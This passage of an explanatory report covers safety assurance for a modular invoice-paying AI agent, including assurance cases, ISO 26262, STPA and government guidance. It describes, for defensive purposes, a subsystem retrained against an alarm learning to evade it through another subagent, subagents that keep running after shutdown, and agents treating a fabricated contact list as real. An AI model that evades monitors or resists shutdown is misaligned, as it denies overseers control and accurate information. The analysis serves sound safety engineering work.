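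A new version of the distance model reduced the average error in that shift from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 and the pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6. With a different type of detector, the losses were smaller, and one of the pedestrian scores didn't change.

The two declines probably had different causes. The new distance model was more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were, so its own test was a poor guide to car detection. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. The new distance model improved the pedestrian score, from 30.5 to 34.2, only when Wu and colleagues also removed the distant pedestrians from the detector's training data.

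A third cause is that two parts' errors may have cancelled out, so that correcting one exposes the other. Testing the whole system after every change would reveal all of these problems, but it gives up some of the promised convenience of replacing parts separately. A strict contract helps in the invoice case. The reader's contract requires it to return "unreadable" instead of guessing and allows one wrong amount in 1,000, a limit the new reader clearly exceeds. The new reader would have passed a test that measured only the share of correct results.

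### Training a part for the good of the whole

A developer can also make a part's score reflect its effect on the whole agent. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a scoring function for each component. For the invoice reader, this would mean taking two different outputs for the same invoice, running the rest of the agent several times from each, and training the scorer to predict which output leads to better final results. If the final measure penalises wrong payments heavily enough, the scorer will score a blank above a plausible error.

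The developer then rewrites the reader's prompt or trains its model to raise this score, without running the whole agent for every attempt. Optimas keeps a change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set. It then updates the scorers, because changing one part affects which outputs are useful from the others.

Optimas beat the competing methods by an average of 11.9 per cent on five systems, for tasks such as product recommendation and medical questions. The average is 10.6 per cent if each result is compared with the best alternative in the study, including leaving the system alone. Optimas improved all five systems, whereas DSPy, a popular tool for optimising prompts, raised one system's score by a third but cut the product recommender's accuracy from 21.2 to 18.2 per cent. The learned scorers picked the output that was better for the whole system 78 per cent of the time,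 while a general language model judging the same outputs did no better than chance.

All five measures were of task performance, so the study doesn't show that the method makes a system safer. The method would also worsen anything the final measure leaves out if doing so raised the score. Accepting several changes together is also risky. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a system that improves its own detection of faked medical images, accepted seven changes in one batch after each had passed as safe individually. Together, the changes left the system recognising only 72 per cent of the fakes, and ten more rounds of improvement didn't repair the damage.

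### Training that silences the alarm

Retraining a subsystem to fix a fault is most dangerous when the training penalizes alarms. Suppose the updater tries to open the payroll on 100 nights, and an alarm catches 95 of the attempts. The developer retrains the updater with a penalty for every alarm, and the alarms stop. The updater may have stopped trying to open the payroll. Or it may now make all 100 attempts in the way the alarm always missed, perhaps by asking another subagent to fetch the file. The firm would then still have the fault but could no longer detect it. Both outcomes earn a perfect training score, because the training penalizes only the attempts that the alarm catches.

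A second alarm that plays no part in the training can distinguish the two cases, but a pass becomes weaker evidence as the developer tests more repairs against it. This is the same retry problem, except that the developer is retrying instead of the model. Suppose the alarm misses a faulty updater 5 per cent of the time and its misses are independent. If the developer tries ten repairs and none of them works, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the developer would naturally deploy that one.

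Changing what the updater can reach is safer. If no subsystem it can contact has access to the payroll, its attempts to reach the payroll are harmless, and the firm can leave the alarm out of training and keep using it to check whether the attempts continue. This does not work when the updater makes mistakes in its assigned job. An updater that approves forged changes of account cannot work without write access to the supplier records, so the firm has to replace it or give the job back to a clerk.

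## What the design asks of safety engineering

A firm that has tested its reader, restricted its payer and prepared a fallback still has to decide whether the whole agent may handle real money. Safety engineers have long made such decisions about cars, aircraft and oil platforms. Their standards allow some reasoning from parts to the whole, but only under strict conditions, and subagents that run on the same model fail to meet an important one.

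### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a person can check, such as a test result or a proof. Britain made these arguments, called safety cases, compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. But they can become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

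The main claim about the invoice agent must be specific enough that it could be proved false. Suppose the firm claims that, in a month of 200,000 invoices, the agent will pay the wrong amount at most 20 times and never pay a stranger, and that staff can stop it and trace its mistakes in time to limit the damage. The supporting claims might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A reason to doubt it |
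|---|---|---|
| Reader: at most one amount in 1,000 is wrong | Subsystem test, then live monitoring | New suppliers' invoices may not resemble the sample |
| Checker: it catches 95 per cent of the reader's wrong amounts | Subsystem test on the reader's real errors | Both may run on the same model |
| Payer: it pays only accounts in the supplier records, and each invoice once | Subsystem test and a reading of the code | Something else may change the records |
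| Orchestrator: it assigns a payment only after a "Match" | System test, or a program that enforces the rule | Nobody can test every sequence of decisions |
| Interfaces: each subsystem guarantees what the next one assumes | Analysis of the contracts, then system test | Two teams may mean different things by "error" |
| Whole: at most 20 wrong amounts in 200,000 invoices | System test, then live monitoring | No supplier may have changed its layout during the test |
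| Stopping: the operator can halt all payments within five minutes | Drill on the whole agent | Subagents may keep running |
| Recovery: staff can trace a faulty reader's output before the evening's payments leave | Drill on the whole agent, with live traces | Free-text notes may not record their sources |

Subsystem tests provide most of the evidence for the claims about the reader, the checker and the payer, and little for the other five.

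If the reader and the checker perform as claimed, the agent should pay about ten wrong amounts a month. The firm can test that estimate by running the agent on real invoices with a dummy bank while clerks pay the same invoices as usual. If the errors are independent, 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment would show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent stays within the limit of 20 a month. That is three days' work, but an agent that errs at the estimated rate of once in 20,000 invoices has only a 22 per cent chance of making no mistakes in that time. A full month would be a fairer test. If the agent made ten mistakes in 200,000 invoices, the 95 per cent upper bound would be about 17, still within the limit. Staff would have to examine only the invoices on which the agent and the clerks disagreed, but they would miss any mistake that both made.

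The claim about stopping needs to be tested in a drill because stopping the top agent in a hierarchy doesn't necessarily stop the agents below it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe subagents that keep running, unseen, after someone terminates the agent that started them. They recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to its subagents and that every subagent also have a time limit. The time limit matters more when the orchestrator is faulty, since it may never pass the signal on.

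The same paper also suggests testing the human reviewers by adding outputs known to be bad to the approval queue and counting how many they catch. If a firm's safety case relies on a clerk approving the largest payments, this is the only direct way to check whether the clerk still reads them.

### What a car standard allows

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has unusually clear rules for when engineers may use evidence about a system's parts to argue that the whole is safe, though it doesn't apply to office software. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

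A company that makes a microcontroller for many carmakers can't know which cars the chip will be used in. ISO 26262 lets the company develop it as a "safety element out of context". The company writes down assumptions about the future car, such as how quickly the rest of the system will react to a fault signal, and builds the chip to requirements that follow from them. The carmaker then has to check every assumption against the actual car. If one doesn't hold, somebody must change the chip or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

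A software company could sell an invoice reader on the same terms. The company might state that it assumes each file holds one invoice, each invoice gets a fresh session, and a checker runs after the reader. A firm that processes 200 invoices in one session would know that the seller's test results don't cover its use. But a language model's behaviour can depend on features of the input that nobody thought to list, so the reader could perform worse than it did in the seller's tests even if a firm satisfies every stated assumption.

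Aviation has a similar arrangement. Under the guidance document DO-297, a regulator can accept a computing module once and count that acceptance toward the certification of several aircraft, but the aircraft maker still has to show that the installed system is safe.

ISO 26262 also lets engineers split one requirement between two redundant elements, each of which can satisfy it alone. They can divide a grade D requirement into two at grade B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. The lower grades are acceptable because both elements would have to fail before anyone got hurt. Engineers still have to integrate and test the combination to the original grade D.

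The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. In ISO 26262, independence means that no single cause can make both elements fail and that a failure in one can't cascade into the other. A weaker condition, freedom from interference, rules out only cascading failures. When parts with different grades share a computer, engineers must either ensure freedom from interference or develop all the parts to the highest grade present.

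### Whether subagents with one model could qualify

ISO 26262 sorts the ways one software component can interfere with another into problems of timing, memory and information exchange. Separate sandboxes and computing budgets handle timing and memory problems reasonably well. Problems of information exchange are harder to prevent because a subagent's message can have the right format and still be false.

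Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have their own computer but share a group chat and files. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Neither the separate computers nor the mixture of models prevented this, but a record of who had created the file, and from what, might have.

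The reader and the payer could still plausibly achieve freedom from interference for one narrow requirement, such as paying only listed accounts, because nothing the reader returns can change the list.

Under ISO 26262, running two copies of the same software is generally not enough to establish independence. A reader and a checker that share their weights and differ only in their prompts are close to that case. Two different models would be better, but the developer would still have to show by joint tests that they rarely fail together. The error correlations measured so far make it doubtful that they do. So the developer can't justify a weaker test for each of two AI checkers because there are two of them.

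The split into D and QM suits the invoice agent much better. The firm assigns the whole requirement to an ordinary program, here the payer with its list of accounts, and relies on the language models for none of it. The firm then has to show that no model can alter the program, the list or the route to the bank. But no ordinary program can establish that the firm owes the amount on an invoice, so no part of the agent can meet that requirement at level D.

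ISO 26262 is also mainly about malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases such as a camera that works as designed but misinterprets an unusual scene. A reader that misinterprets an unusual invoice is closer to that case than to a malfunction.

### Starting from the loss instead

Leveson addresses accidents in which no part fails with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that begins with the whole system and treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst asks which commands could lead to a loss and what would have to go wrong for a person or program to give them. The method's four steps work as follows for one hazard of the invoice agent.

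Safety engineers need to define the losses and hazards. The loss is money the firm pays but doesn't owe. The hazard is that the agent instructs the bank to make such a payment, and the matching constraint is that the agent must never do so.

Safety engineers draw the control structure as a hierarchy in which commands go down and results, confirmations and alarms come back up as feedback. The operator can start, stop and isolate the subsystems. The orchestrator commands the reader, the checker and the payer, and the payer commands the bank.

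**Look for unsafe commands.** STPA considers each command in four ways. For the orchestrator's command "pay this invoice", the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An electricity bill goes unpaid, which belongs under a separate hazard |
| The orchestrator gives it when it shouldn't | It pays an invoice on which the checker reported a difference |
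| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays on the basis of the reader's fields after the operator has quarantined the reader |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

Safety engineers need to explain how each unsafe command could happen, such as a payment made after a quarantine. In one scenario, an alarm at 3:00 leads the operator to cut off the reader's messages. The orchestrator already holds the fields from six invoices, which the checker has matched against orders that list net prices. At 3:05 the orchestrator sends those fields to the payer, because the quarantine command went only to the reader's sandbox and the orchestrator received no warning that earlier results were suspect.

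In this scenario, the reader stopped when told to, and the payer paid only listed accounts. A test of the quarantine switch would also have passed, since the reader sent nothing more. The control structure does not connect the operator's decision to the payments that depend on it. The analyst therefore adds the constraint that a quarantine must also suspend every payment based on the subsystem's recent output. The payer can enforce this by checking a list of suspended sources before it contacts the bank.

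STPA yields no probabilities, so the firm can't use it to predict whether the agent will stay below 20 wrong amounts a month. The results also depend on how well the analysts know the work. The last step is especially difficult when a language model gives the commands. Engineers can inspect the variables that an ordinary controller uses to represent the state of the system and ask how each could be wrong. They can't do this for an orchestrator, so they have no clear point at which to stop listing possible explanations. It is usually more sensible to enforce the constraint in a program further down the control structure than to keep looking for every reason.

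The two approaches can complement each other. STPA can identify claims about interfaces and stopping that a designer who thinks only about parts would leave out of the assurance case. Tests then provide the evidence for those claims.

### What governments advise about testing

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to test agents individually and then together, partly to learn what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one. It also recommends examining every step of a workflow in an environment close to the real one, and repeating the tests with small variations.

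In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a company based in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that sets which records the agent may use and the most money it may transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside protected hardware, which does the sensitive calculations and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference codes. Like the invoice agent, this design puts the firmest limits on the step where money leaves the company, but the case study reports no test results.

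According to *What is a Baseline?* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, a linear chain passes a tainted input from one agent to the next. A central orchestrator can confine a failure to one agent, but its own problems affect all the agents under it. GovTech also wants logs linked into traces so that an auditor reviewing a loan decision, for instance, can see what the credit scorer, document parser and fraud detector each contributed.

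Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has gone furthest on testing. In its 2025 report on agents under a single organisation's control, Reid and colleagues wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They recommend starting with simulations and increasing the possible harm in stages, combining the simulations with red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and data from real use. They offer these methods as a toolkit for organisations to adapt. The report focuses on unreliable agents and covers deceptive ones much less, so it gives limited help with a model that can detect when it is being tested.

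The institute's August 2026 report, which the Australian government funded and published, more bluntly advises organisations to test the system rather than its components. It recommends making subagents unavailable, corrupting intermediate results and delaying replies, then measuring whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse. The report acknowledges that this is hard because agents and their connections change after deployment, the number of possible states grows very quickly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run many times.

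Taken literally, the advice to test the system, "not its components", is bad for a modular agent, because a system test can miss a weak reader if a good checker catches its errors. IMDA's combination of component and system tests is the better rule.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes systems of several agents working together with limited human supervision. But on 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed multi-agent systems only as a proposed use case, with no draft of the controls. (An executive order in September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The project covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even the finished controls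 would answer only part of the firm's question.

### Which of these rules bind anyone

None of this guidance by itself requires a private firm to test its agent in a particular way. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA refers organisations to GovTech's framework as a source of controls. NIST states that nobody has to use its overlays. The August 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't commit the Australian government to any course of action, and the institute's 2025 report is also advisory.

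Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has published the closest thing to a rule, and it covers only government agencies. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* says agencies are "expected to apply" it, but the DTA also describes it as best-practice guidance, so it is unclear how binding it is. Under its four evaluation criteria, agencies "must" test agents against unexpected inputs and evaluate how agents interact with tools, memory and their environment. None of the criteria is specifically about how one agent affects another.

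In autumn 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) presents its considerations as illustrative, but banks can expect examiners to ask about them, including whether a bank can contain a failing agent and recover while critical business continues. The OCC also suggests classifying agents by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start a payment may deserve stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

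### Testing again after a part changes

One of the main attractions of a modular agent is that its parts are easy to replace, so the firm needs to know how much of its evidence still holds after each change. The assurance case helps by showing which claims depended on the old part.

| Change | Claims to re-examine | Claims that should still stand |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt for the reader | Reader, checker, interfaces, whole | Payer, stopping |
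| A new version of the shared model | All except the payer's | Payer |
| The bank takes longer to confirm payments | Payer, interfaces, whole | Reader, checker |
| A new subagent that updates supplier records | Payer, orchestrator, interfaces, whole, stopping, recovery | Reader, checker |

The first row includes the checker, even though nobody has changed it, because the new reader may make different errors from the old one. The checker may have caught 95 per cent of the old reader's errors, but it may not catch as many of the new reader's.

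IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which events trigger a review, such as a model update, a changed tool, unusual behaviour or a new legal requirement. It suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. That is a reasonable default, but a short edit can have a large effect. Replacing "return 'unreadable' if unsure" with "give your best estimate" changes one line of a prompt, yet it could let many more of the reader's mistakes past the checker. The firm would do better to base the level of review on the claims a change affects.

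Repeating a month-long trial after every edit would lose much of the benefit of having subsystems that are easy to replace. A faster method is to run the old and new versions of the whole agent on the same 10,000 invoices from the previous day, each with a dummy bank. If the versions treat 50 invoices differently, one person spending a minute on each can review them in under an hour. This comparison shows what the change improved and what it broke, but not the mistakes that both versions make. It also can't show how other agents or suppliers would have responded to the new version, so a major change still needs a gradual release.

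Some changes happen without anyone editing the agent, such as when a supplier adopts a new layout. A firm that retests only after its own edits would miss such a change until the errors reached its accounts. The DTA's criteria include periodic re-validation for ongoing compliance.

### When the parts come from different suppliers

The firm may buy its reader from one company, rent the model behind it from another and use its bank's software for payments. Each supplier may have tested its own product carefully, but none has tested this combination.

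Carmakers deal with this through a development interface agreement, defined in ISO 26262, in which customer and supplier settle who will do which safety work and what evidence they will exchange. IMDA similarly advises organisations using agents to clarify in contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and for separate credentials. If a supplier won't provide them, IMDA suggests looking for another product or giving the agent less to do. For a rented model, the firm would also want a fixed version and notice before it changes, because an unannounced change could invalidate most of the assurance case.

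In another of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines agents that come with outside software to the software supplier's own platform. Suppliers have tested their agents there, but perhaps not on actions in other companies' systems.

Contracts between companies don't settle who is responsible for an accident in which every supplier met its specification. If the furniture supplier gets paid twice because the payer and the orchestrator define "error" differently, neither subsystem's supplier has obviously failed to meet its specification. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility in advance to roles such as the system's owner, instead of relying on an investigation to find a single culprit. The firm that assembled the parts is the natural owner of the claim that they work safely together, since no supplier can see the whole system.

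Even that firm may not see all of it. Suppose its agent emails the furniture supplier about a disputed price, and the supplier now uses its own agent to answer. Reid and colleagues point out that the system then includes an agent the firm doesn't govern, even if the firm still thinks of the system as internal. The firm can't test that agent, replace it or shut it down, so its assurance case can rely only on what its own subsystems do with the reply.
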